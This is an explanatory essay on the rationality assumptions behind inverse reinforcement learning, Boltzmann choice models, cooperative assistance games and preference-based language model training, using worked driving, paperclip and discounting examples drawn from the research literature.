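# Rationality assumptions in learning human values: inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

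## The assumptions value learning makes about people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a rule for scoring behavior, and software learns by trial and error to score as high as it can. This suits chess, where a win is easy to score, much better than cleaning a table, where it is unclear what the score should be. With IRL, the programmer instead supplies examples of people cleaning tables, and an algorithm infers the scoring rule from them.

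*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover a controller's cost function from its optimal behaviour. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The largest published application so far recommends driving routes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

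AI safety researchers hope that machines can learn human values from human behaviour, so that nobody has to write those values down. In an assistance game, a formal setting described in the next section, the machine also acts on what it has inferred while it is still uncertain. Both approaches need a model of how people's wants lead to their actions, and the usual model assumes that people are rational.

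### States, rewards, policies and planners

In a model of someone's drive home from work each evening, the states are the junctions and the actions are the turnings at each junction. The environment is the road network, which determines the probability that a turning leads to a given junction. A reward function represents what the driver wants by giving a number to each state and action. For example, the driver might lose one point for every minute on the road and gain five for a view of the sea.

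A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, here which way to turn at every junction. The value of an action, usually written Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the reward that follows. Most models multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, so that they count for less. The drive-home example omits discounting. The motorway takes 30 minutes and has a value of −30. The coast road takes 36 minutes, but the view raises its value to −31. The best policy is to take the motorway. Regret is the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one, so a driver who always takes the coast road has a regret of one point per trip.

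The term "planner" comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A planner is the map from a person's reward function to their policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. A perfect planner maps this driver's wants to taking the motorway, while a planner that underestimates the coast road's travel time by six minutes maps the same wants to taking the coast road.

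In the basic IRL problem, the observer knows the environment and the policy and must infer the reward function. In more realistic versions, the observer has only a sample of trips instead of the full policy. Ng and Russell assumed an optimal planner, which turns the problem into a list of inequalities. At every junction, the turn the driver takes must have a value at least as high as that of every other available turn. Since values are sums of rewards, each inequality is linear in the unknown rewards. Any reward function that satisfies all the inequalities is a candidate, and there are usually a great many.

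Imitation learning avoids inferring a reward function by copying the person's policy directly. But a copied route is little help when the motorway closes, while a correct reward function would still apply.

### Four assumptions

The phrase "the human is rational" usually bundles together four claims:

1. The person has one fixed and complete reward function.
2. The person knows what it is.
3. The person acts on it optimally, or nearly so.
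4. The machine knows how the person errs.

They can fail separately, and they call for different repairs.

"Fixed", in assumption 1, means that the view is worth the same five minutes on Friday as on Monday. "Complete" means that the driver can compare any two outcomes, so they would always give up the sea view to save some number of minutes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that aligning a machine with "human rewards" assumes preferences are static, complete, and independent of context and of other people. Even a careful driver has no such reward function if they cannot weigh an hour with the children against an hour by the water.

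Assumption 2 is easy to miss because it is part of the definition of a planner, which in Armstrong and Mindermann's words "transforms knowledge of the reward function into a plan of action". In the economic models of sequential choice that Rawat and Rust survey, the decision maker also sees temporary influences on their own preferences that the observer cannot see. If the driver moved to town last week and has never taken the coast road, they do not yet know whether the view is worth six minutes. Their trips in the first month are partly a way to find out, but an algorithm that relies on assumption 2 will treat them as evidence of what the driver already prefers.

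Assumption 3 is what most people mean by rationality. It allows for mistakes, and random ones do little harm because they average out over enough trips, but systematic mistakes do not average out. Armstrong and Mindermann mention time-inconsistent choices, loss aversion, forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs. A driver who chooses the coast road every evening because he underestimates the driving time leaves the same record as one who chooses it because he loves the sea.

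Assumption 4 concerns the machine's knowledge, not the person's conduct. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes an IRL algorithm as inverting a behavioural model. The algorithm assumes a planner and infers which reward would have led that planner to produce the observed policy. If the assumed planner includes the driver's six-minute misjudgement, the algorithm can allow for it, and the driver need not be rational. If the assumed planner is wrong, the algorithm may infer the wrong reward even from a nearly flawless driver. Many of the theorems below come from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), and all the theorems in that paper depend on the assumed planner being the real one. The same researchers concede that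 human demonstrations rarely fit either of the standard planners perfectly.

### The Boltzmann model

One of those standard planners is the optimal one. The other is Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as the most common model of imperfect choice in machine learning. A Boltzmann-rational person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

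P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. The rationality parameter β sets how closely the person's choices follow value. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the person always takes the best option.

With only two options, the probability of choosing the better one simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the difference in value. For the driver, Δ is 1. If β is also 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The driver then takes the motorway on about 73% of evenings and the coast road on the other 27%, for an average regret of 0.27 points per trip. At β = 5, the driver would take the motorway more than 99% of the time.

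Now take a second driver, who has β = 5 but cares one fifth as much about everything. Each minute subtracts 0.2 points for this driver, and the view adds 1. The motorway has a value of −6 and the coast road −6.2, so Δ is 0.2. The product βΔ is again 1, so this driver also takes the motorway on 73% of evenings. The two drivers behave alike on any road network, because the second driver's β is five times as large and every difference in value is one fifth as large. An observer can therefore infer only the product of β and the reward from a driver's choices.

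In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) study the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake looks just like an erratic player with a lot at stake. They fix the overall size of the reward by convention and then estimate the noise. If the convention is off by some factor, the noise estimate is off by the same factor, but the relative weights are still correct. An observer can therefore learn that the view is worth five minutes to the driver, but not whether the driver is being careless about something important or careful about something trivial.

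The 73% can also be explained without treating the coast-road evenings as mistakes. Rawat and Rust derive exactly the same formula for a person who never makes a mistake. In their version, each option has an extra, fluctuating value that the person sees and the observer does not. If those fluctuations follow a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution, then perfect choices look Boltzmann-random to the observer. On 27% of evenings, the driver may simply need something from the shop on the coast road. The choice frequencies are the same whether the driver is making mistakes or shopping, but a machine that "corrected" those trips would help the driver who errs and annoy the one who needs the shop.

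### What remains hidden when the agent is perfect

Even if the observer knows that the driver is flawless, the driver's behavior doesn't settle what the reward is. A driver who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer any route, so every policy is optimal for them, including the observed one. The all-zero reward therefore satisfies every inequality on Ng and Russell's list. They called the abundance of solutions "degeneracy" and proposed picking the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. This rule of thumb selects among the candidates but adds no evidence about which is true.

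Shifting and rescaling rewards is a milder problem. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying every state's reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore create the same incentives as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial, which seems right for an optimal agent, provided it receives the added constant whatever it does. If the driver gets two extra points per minute only until they get home, the motorway's total becomes 30 and the coast road's becomes 41, so the constant gives the driver a reason to take longer.

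Rescaling the rewards also changes behaviour when choice is noisy. At a fixed β, doubling the rewards would raise the driver's probability of choosing the better option from 73% to 88%, which an observer would notice. Skalse and colleagues find that Boltzmann behaviour with a known β determines the scale of the reward, while perfect behaviour does not. A noisy person's choices therefore give more information about scale than a perfect person's, but only because assumption 4 specifies the exact form and amount of the noise.

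Another ambiguity survives even then. Pay the driver five points for reaching a petrol station and take five points back when they leave it. Every route home has the same total as before, so nothing about the driver's behaviour changes. The general version, potential shaping, attaches an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ like this:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

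The agent gains reward when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves, and the discount factor makes the two amounts cancel exactly. Only the starting state's number remains, and it is the same for every route from that state.

Cao and colleagues calculate how much of the reward remains undetermined when the agent's noise level is known. With 100 junctions and three turnings at each, there are 300 rewards to find. The choice probabilities at each junction must add up to one, so they supply only two independent facts per junction, or 200 in all. That leaves 100 unknowns, one per junction, which no amount of data from the same environment can determine. They attribute this to the difficulty of separating what the agent enjoys now from what it expects to enjoy later.

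Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always set the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. With β = 1, that gives −0.31 for the motorway turning and −1.31 for the coast turning, and it fits the driver's behaviour perfectly. This reward describes someone who likes the act of turning towards the motorway and is indifferent to everything that follows. If the motorway traffic were sent on an hour's detour, the model would still predict the motorway on 73% of evenings, while the real driver would take the coast road. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn transport planners that a reward that reproduces today's trips may not predict the effects of a toll or a closure.

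Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the machine will only act in the environment where it learned. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data then leave only ambiguities that don't affect the optimal policy. These ambiguities can matter when the environment changes, and the obvious remedy is to observe the agent in more than one environment. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a maze that always heads for square x. Square x may be the only rewarding square, or square y, which lies on the way, may also have value. Both explanations predict the same path in that maze. If the walls are moved so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y instead, which reveals that y has value and roughly how much.

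In simulations on ten-by-ten mazes, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on the square where it was least accurate. An experimenter who could freely redesign the environment could do far better by finding the best and worst states, then offering the agent a choice between staying in its current state and a gamble between those two. The odds at which the agent switches give the reward of its current state, to any precision the experimenter likes.

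Such freedom is unrealistic for people, but two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues prove that if the observer knows the noise level, and the environments or the discount factors differ in the right way, the reward is determined up to a constant. The choice of environments also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grid worlds in which lessons from the first yield a reward that works in both, while lessons from the second leave an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. Economists often assume instead that they already know the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", since a wrong guess gives wrong rewards that fit the data just as well.

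Watching the driver in a second town helps only if the driver wants the same things there (assumption 1) and the observer's model of the driver's planning is correct in both towns (assumption 4). Armstrong and Mindermann prove that when both the reward and the planner are unknown, even observing behavior in every possible environment may not be enough to separate the two.

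## The case for assuming a rational human

Researchers who assume rationality regard it as a first approximation, and few of them believe that people are rational. They argue that an observer has to assume some planner before inferring anything, and that the rational planner, perfect or noisy, is the simplest one under which behaviour has a purpose.

### From optimal behaviour to constraints on the reward

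Ng and Russell wanted to learn rewards instead of copying policies because, in a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes, the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the person's whole policy and the reward depends only on the state. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities that the person's chosen actions lead from each state to every other, and let Pₐ be the same table for an alternative action a. The value V of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the person goes next:

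V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, shows, the reward of the current state is the same whichever action the person takes, so it drops out of the comparison. The policy is optimal exactly when no alternative leads to better states on average, which means that P₁V is at least as large as PₐV everywhere. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

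(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The observer knows everything in this expression except R. Because the condition is linear in R, the observer can search the candidates with linear programming, a fast, standard method.

Suppose the driver from the previous section has a free Saturday, can spend each hour at the beach or at home, and always goes to the beach and stays there. The condition then requires only that the beach's reward be at least as large as home's. To choose among the rewards that meet it, Ng and Russell apply their widest-margin rule with a cap on the size of the rewards and an adjustable penalty on large ones. With a cap of one point and a small penalty, the beach gets 1 and home gets −1. The method would assign the same two rewards to somebody who slightly prefers the beach and somebody who can't stand being at home.

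A single slip does more damage, because if the driver leaves the beach for home just once, staying and leaving must both be optimal. That requires the two places to have equal rewards, however many hours the driver spent at the beach. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that margin methods run into trouble quite often, either because the person behaves imperfectly or because the observer's model leaves out something the person cares about.

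### From optimal to noisy choice

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a machine can perform nearly as well as an expert without finding the expert's true reward. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes on the road and views of the sea. The driver who takes the motorway on 73% of evenings averages 31.6 minutes and 0.27 views per trip. Any policy with the same averages earns the same reward as the driver, whatever the weights are. But when there are dozens of routes, many mixtures of them have the same averages.

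Ziebart and colleagues break the tie with the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the principle is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits the data, because any other would build in preferences that the data don't show. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is the Boltzmann model applied to entire routes:

P(route) ∝ exp(total reward of the route)

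Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a route's probability by about 2.7. The rationality parameter β is left out because multiplying all the reward weights by β has the same effect.

The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and works backwards from the destination to find how likely a Boltzmann-rational driver would be to take each turn. It then works forwards to find that driver's average minutes and views. If the simulated driver spends longer on the road than the real one, the algorithm raises the penalty on minutes and repeats the process until the averages match. These weights also make the observed trips most probable. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe the modelled person as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomising. The bonus lets the algorithm treat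 poor choices as random mistakes, so an occasional hour at home would now lower the estimate of how much the driver likes the beach instead of erasing it.

"Noisily rational" can mean more than one thing, though. A driver might have three equally good routes, two of which share their first turning. Bayesian IRL, an earlier method, applies the Boltzmann formula at each turning and assumes the driver chooses perfectly from then on. It gives the shared turning a probability of one half, so the two routes that share it get a quarter each and the third gets a half. The 2008 maximum-entropy model gives each route one third. But when actions have uncertain outcomes, that model is biased towards risky actions, because it counts randomness in the world as well as in the person's choices. Gleave and Toyer recommend the later version, maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's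 choices, given what the person knows at the time.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units recorded over 100,000 miles of driving. They described each road segment by features such as road type, speed and number of lanes, trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403. For 53% of those trips, the predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance the taxi drove. The share was 47% for a margin method, about 50% for the turn-by-turn Boltzmann model, and 43% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. Most of the gain over the fastest-route model came from learning the weights, and the particular form of the noise added a few points. The method is still in use, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) adopts it for very large populations of interacting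 agents as the "least biased explanation of the data".

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a machine should have one permanent goal, which is to maximise the person's reward, rather than adopt the person's reward function as its own. A machine that watches people in the morning will infer that they want coffee, and it should help them get coffee rather than seek it for itself. The paper also objects to learning purely by watching. The most efficient way to make a cup of coffee is a poor way to teach coffee-making, because it doesn't show where the spare beans are or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

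Russell, one of the paper's four authors, later expressed the idea as three principles in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain about those preferences, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The second principle is the basis of the off-switch game, in which this uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let a person turn it off.

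An assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a CIRL game, gives each principle a formal counterpart. It consists of:

- a set S of world states
- a set of actions for the human, Aᴴ, and another for the machine, Aᴿ
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which depend on both players' actions
- a set Θ of possible values of θ, the parameter that represents what the human wants
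- one reward function for both players, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)
- a starting distribution P₀(s, θ), which both players know
- a discount factor γ

At the start of the game, a state and a value of θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. On every turn, both players see the state, act, and see each other's action. Both earn the same reward, but the machine doesn't see it, because the reward might reveal θ. The machine chooses its actions based only on the history of states and actions.

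Games in which two players share a goal but hold different information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore imagine a single coordinator who sees what both players see and doesn't know θ. On each turn, the coordinator gives the machine an action and the human a rule such as "if θ is this, do that". The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent acting under uncertainty. Its hidden states are pairs of a world state and a value of θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| of them. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ.

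The reduced problem can still be large. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from on every turn.

This theorem assumes much more about the human than IRL does. IRL's ideal human only has to do their own job well. In an assistance game, the human must know θ from the first move, so assumption 2 from the previous section is now part of the rules. The ideal human must also know what the machine believes and how each action will change that belief, and choose actions partly for that effect. If several pairs of policies are equally good, the two players have to settle on the same pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair as the best that human and machine could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. They concede that programming both players this way is "clearly infeasible in reality".

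### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show why a good teacher departs from expert behaviour. A human and a machine make office supplies. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The machine then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The machine initially treats all values of θ as equally likely.

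A human who ignores the machine earns 2(1 − θ) from making two staples, 2θ from two paperclips and 1 from one of each. Two staples are best when θ is below one half, and two paperclips are best when it is above. All three options tie when θ is one half, so making one of each is never the only best choice.

Now suppose the machine expects this expert behaviour. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Since the reward is linear in θ, the machine can act as if θ were 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5, compared with 50 for fifty of each and 22.5 for ninety paperclips, so it makes ninety staples. By the same reasoning, if it sees two paperclips, it makes ninety paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5. Fifty of each are then worth 50, while ninety of either kind are worth only 45, so it makes fifty of each.

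A human who knows this can add up both rounds:

| Human makes | Machine makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 2θ + 90θ = 92θ |

Making one of each earns more in total than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 ≈ 0.446. It earns more than making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 ≈ 0.554. The human should therefore make one of each when θ is between those limits. At θ = 0.49, for instance, two staples would earn 1.02 in the first round, while one of each earns only 1. But making two staples would lead to ninety more, for a total of 46.92, while making one of each leads to a total of 51. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 points in the first round and gains 4.1 later.

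If the machine takes the human's actual policy into account, its replies stay the same. When the human makes one of each, the machine now infers that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, a range that still averages one half. When the human makes two staples, it still infers a low θ. Neither player can then gain by changing policy. A machine that still assumes the human is an expert will wrongly conclude that θ is exactly one half, but it will make the right supplies.

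Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total reward only from 69 to about 69.3. But the example shows that even when the machine expects expert behaviour, and the human is perfectly rational and wants to help, expert behaviour may not be the human's best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption of expert demonstration.

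They also compared expert and instructive demonstrations on a simulated grid, using 500 randomly drawn rewards. An expert demonstration went straight to the best square and stayed there, while an instructive one also visited other good areas. The machine learned better from the instructive demonstrations on every measure, including regret. But the demonstrator was a program, so the experiment shows what good teaching could achieve, not how people teach.

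The researchers also varied how rational the machine assumed its teacher to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A machine that assumes random behaviour (β near zero) learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that assumes perfection can't distinguish between the many rewards that share the same best path. Assuming some noise may therefore help even when the teacher is ideal.

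### Arguments for the idealisation

The simplest argument for assuming a rational human is that it makes IRL tractable. Perfect rationality turns IRL into a linear program. Boltzmann rationality gives a simple formula for every choice probability, and in environments without chance, the search for maximum-entropy weights can't get stuck at a local optimum that falls short of the best solution. Rawat and Rust call the noise distribution behind the formula restrictive but note how much it reduces computation. Normally distributed noise would be just as natural, but the probabilities would have no simple formula. Tractability doesn't make the model true, but a more accurate model is of little use if nobody can fit it.

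The idealisation also allows a machine to outperform the person it learned from. A machine that matches the driver's averages does only as well as the driver, with a regret of 0.27 points per trip. If it instead treats the coast-road evenings as mistakes and maximises the inferred reward, it will take the motorway every time. A learned reward can also remain useful when the policy it came from no longer works. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A robot that had learned by imitation failed completely, while one that had learned a transferable reward found a new way to crawl. Both benefits depend on the machine having the right reward, which an imitator doesn't need.

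A third argument is that rationality is a useful bias in the statistical sense, meaning an assumption the learner starts with. An observer who considers any planner, however irrational, can explain a trip to the fridge as a failed attempt to leave the house. Assuming rationality rules this out, so the observer has to explain the behaviour by the reward. People seem to interpret each other in a similar way. Rawat and Rust survey cognitive science research that models how people understand other people's actions as inverse planning, in which an observer asks what goals and beliefs would have made an action sensible. This habit would be of little use unless behaviour were largely goal-directed, though people also see goals where there are none.

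The last argument is that Boltzmann choice may itself be rational. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise a result by Ortega and Braun about a person who starts out indifferent between the options and has to spend effort to work out which is better. The cost of that effort grows with the distance between the final choice probabilities and the indifferent starting point:

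expected value − (1/β) × (distance from indifference)

The distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The policy that maximises the whole expression is the Boltzmann policy.

For the driver with β = 1, choosing at random has an expected value of −30.5 and takes no effort. Always taking the motorway has a value of −30, but it takes 0.69 points of effort, for a total of −30.69. Taking it 73% of the time has a value of −30.27 and takes only 0.11 points of effort, for a total of −30.38, which is the best available. On this account, the driver sometimes takes the coast road because always avoiding it would take more effort than it is worth. A machine that can compare routes with almost no effort has no reason to copy this behaviour.

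The derivation depends on the person starting out indifferent between the options. A driver with a habitual route starts out favoring that route, which changes the formula. Rawat and Rust cite a similar result in economics, where learning about the options takes effort, but they note that it covers only a single choice. For a sequence of choices, the model would also have to track what the person has learned so far. They also see no obvious reason why people should value randomness for its own sake, as the maximum-entropy formula implies if taken literally.

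### What economists can recover

Economists have worked with these assumptions since the 1980s. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe people who make a series of choices, each the best available given what they believe about the future. Rawat and Rust find that these models and maximum causal entropy IRL use nearly identical equations. The economists mainly want to predict how people would respond to untried policies. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, but the tax has varied too little for anyone to learn its effects from past changes. Researchers fitted a model of how Danes buy and trade cars, then used it to simulate a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol. In the simulation, most citizens were better off, revenue from cars rose and carbon emissions fell.

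Economists also try to infer what people believe, which makes the problem much harder. In the town with 100 junctions and three turnings at each, a driver's policy provides 200 independent facts. If the driver may believe anything about where each turning leads, the beliefs, rewards and discount factor together make up more than 30,000 unknowns. The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the real frequencies. The observer can then measure those frequencies and treat the beliefs as known. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded behaviour, without a model of the environment, implicitly make the same assumption.

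When a person's goal is obvious, an observer can sometimes take it as given and infer the person's beliefs from their behavior. In professional tennis, for example, it is reasonable to assume that the server wants to win the game. Researchers who took winning as the reward used the direction of serves to infer what servers believed about their chances, and attributed poor choices of serve to mistaken beliefs. A machine that is learning human values usually can't take the goal as given.

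Recovering rewards also requires a fixed reference point, and a few settings offer a credible one. In a 2026 study of serialised fiction, Lee, Sudhir and Wang assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing further from it. Setting the value of quitting to zero let them separate how much readers enjoyed the current episode from how much they looked forward to later ones. Options whose value is zero for everyone are harder to think of in ordinary life.

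When the assumptions are roughly right, the models can predict well. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, one of them the fiction study, in which a model fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. They also note that some predictions hold for every reward that fits the data, so the observer doesn't need to know which is correct. The models' accuracy is good evidence that they capture how people respond to changed incentives, but weaker evidence about what people value, since a model that mistakes a stable bias for a preference could predict just as well.

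### The same model in language model training

Developers of language models use the Boltzmann model when they train on human preferences. A person compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, by assuming that

P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the two-option formula from the previous section with β set to 1, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Christiano and colleagues, who popularised the approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes slip no matter how far apart the scores are.

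Comparing two answers is easier than demonstrating a good one, and the person doesn't have to plan ahead. But the formula still assumes that raters know what they want and make only random errors, which become rarer as the difference in value between the answers grows. If most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will learn that confidence is valuable.

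### Replacing the ideal human

Russell accepts that people are not rational and proposes to give the machine a better model of them. His example in *Human Compatible* is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. The sensible conclusion from Lee's losing moves is that he wanted to win but couldn't see far enough ahead, not that he wanted to lose. Russell wants machines to make this kind of allowance in general, by learning how emotion, limited foresight and existing commitments affect what people do, and using that knowledge to infer people's preferences from their actions.

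The assistance game can include such a model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that many IRL algorithms are equivalent to a machine's best response to some fixed human policy, and the expert's policy is only one possibility. Malik and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made it practical to use others. Because the human knows θ and sees everything the machine sees, an algorithm can calculate the value of each human action for each θ, then apply whatever rule the human uses to choose actions from those values, such as Boltzmann choice. The algorithm no longer has to search through tens of thousands of coordinator's rules on every turn.

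Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, go further and treat the human's decision rule as a fixed part of the machine's environment. The machine then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the human no longer has to be rational or coordinate with it. But the designer has to write down the human's decision rule, including any tendency to teach, and the machine's inferences about θ are only as accurate as that rule. AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that helps build houses in Minecraft, trains with a simulated human whose decision rule is fixed in this way.

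## Modelling human mistakes explicitly

Russell's proposal to give machines a better model of people assumes that people have reward functions and that the problem is the planner. If so, the solution is a planner that makes the same mistakes people do.

### Mistakes that repeat

The Boltzmann model allows only for random mistakes that are independent of each other, so taking the worse route today makes a Boltzmann-rational driver no more likely to take it tomorrow. But the driver who underestimates the coast road by six minutes makes the same mistake every evening. This driver thinks both routes take 30 minutes, so the coast road seems to be worth −25 and the motorway −30. With β = 1, the driver takes the coast road on more than 99% of evenings. An algorithm that assumes the driver knows the true times can explain this only by raising the value of the view from 5 points to 11. More data makes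 the algorithm more certain of this wrong answer.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wants to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still fail to identify what this person values. Treating mistakes as random noise also ignores their direction. For example, a student might start a paper a month early, expect it to take two weeks and miss the deadline. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues point out in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) that a noise model can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Knowing that people usually underestimate how long tasks take points to the first explanation.

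### Preferring 10 today and 15 next week

The best-studied systematic error is in how people value delayed rewards. Most IRL algorithms assume exponential discounting, in which each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor γ. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In its simplest form, a reward r that is d days away has a present value of r/(1 + d).

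Suppose a hyperbolic discounter can have 10 points on one day or 15 points on the next. The choice depends on how far off the first day is:

| Days until the 10 | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 | tie |
| 5 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 | 15/7 ≈ 2.14 | 15 |

Five days before the reward of 10 is available, the person prefers to wait for the later reward of 15. When the day comes, they take the 10. An exponential discounter never switches like this, because delaying both rewards by five days multiplies both values by γ⁵ and leaves their order unchanged.

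Suppose the reward of 10 is a doughnut today and the reward of 15 is a good meal tomorrow, and a standard IRL algorithm assumes exponential discounting with γ = 0.9. If its data include only last-minute choices, when the person picks the doughnut, it infers that the doughnut's reward is at least 0.9 times the meal's, which is 13.5 if the meal's reward is fixed at 15. Choices made five days ahead, when the person picks the meal, imply that the doughnut is worth at most 13.5. An algorithm that assumes a perfect planner can fit both sets of choices only by setting the doughnut's reward to exactly 13.5, which makes the person indifferent. A Boltzmann algorithm will treat the more consistent pattern in its data as the preference and the rest as noise, so if most of the data are last-minute choices, it will learn that the person prefers the doughnut.

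The discounting formula doesn't determine how such a person plans. Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits at the step after that have a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0. Before the person buys the membership, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

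A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys a gym membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys one. If the naive person pays and leaves, an algorithm that assumes a perfect exponential discounter has to infer that this person doesn't mind paying the fee or even enjoys it.

### Inferring the bias along with the preference

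Evans and colleagues infer a person's biases and preferences at the same time. Their algorithm considers a large set of possible people. Each assigns a value to every restaurant in a small town, has some beliefs about which ones are open, a noise level and a discount rate, and is either naive, sophisticated or time-consistent. The algorithm calculates how likely each possible person would be to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those more likely to take it.

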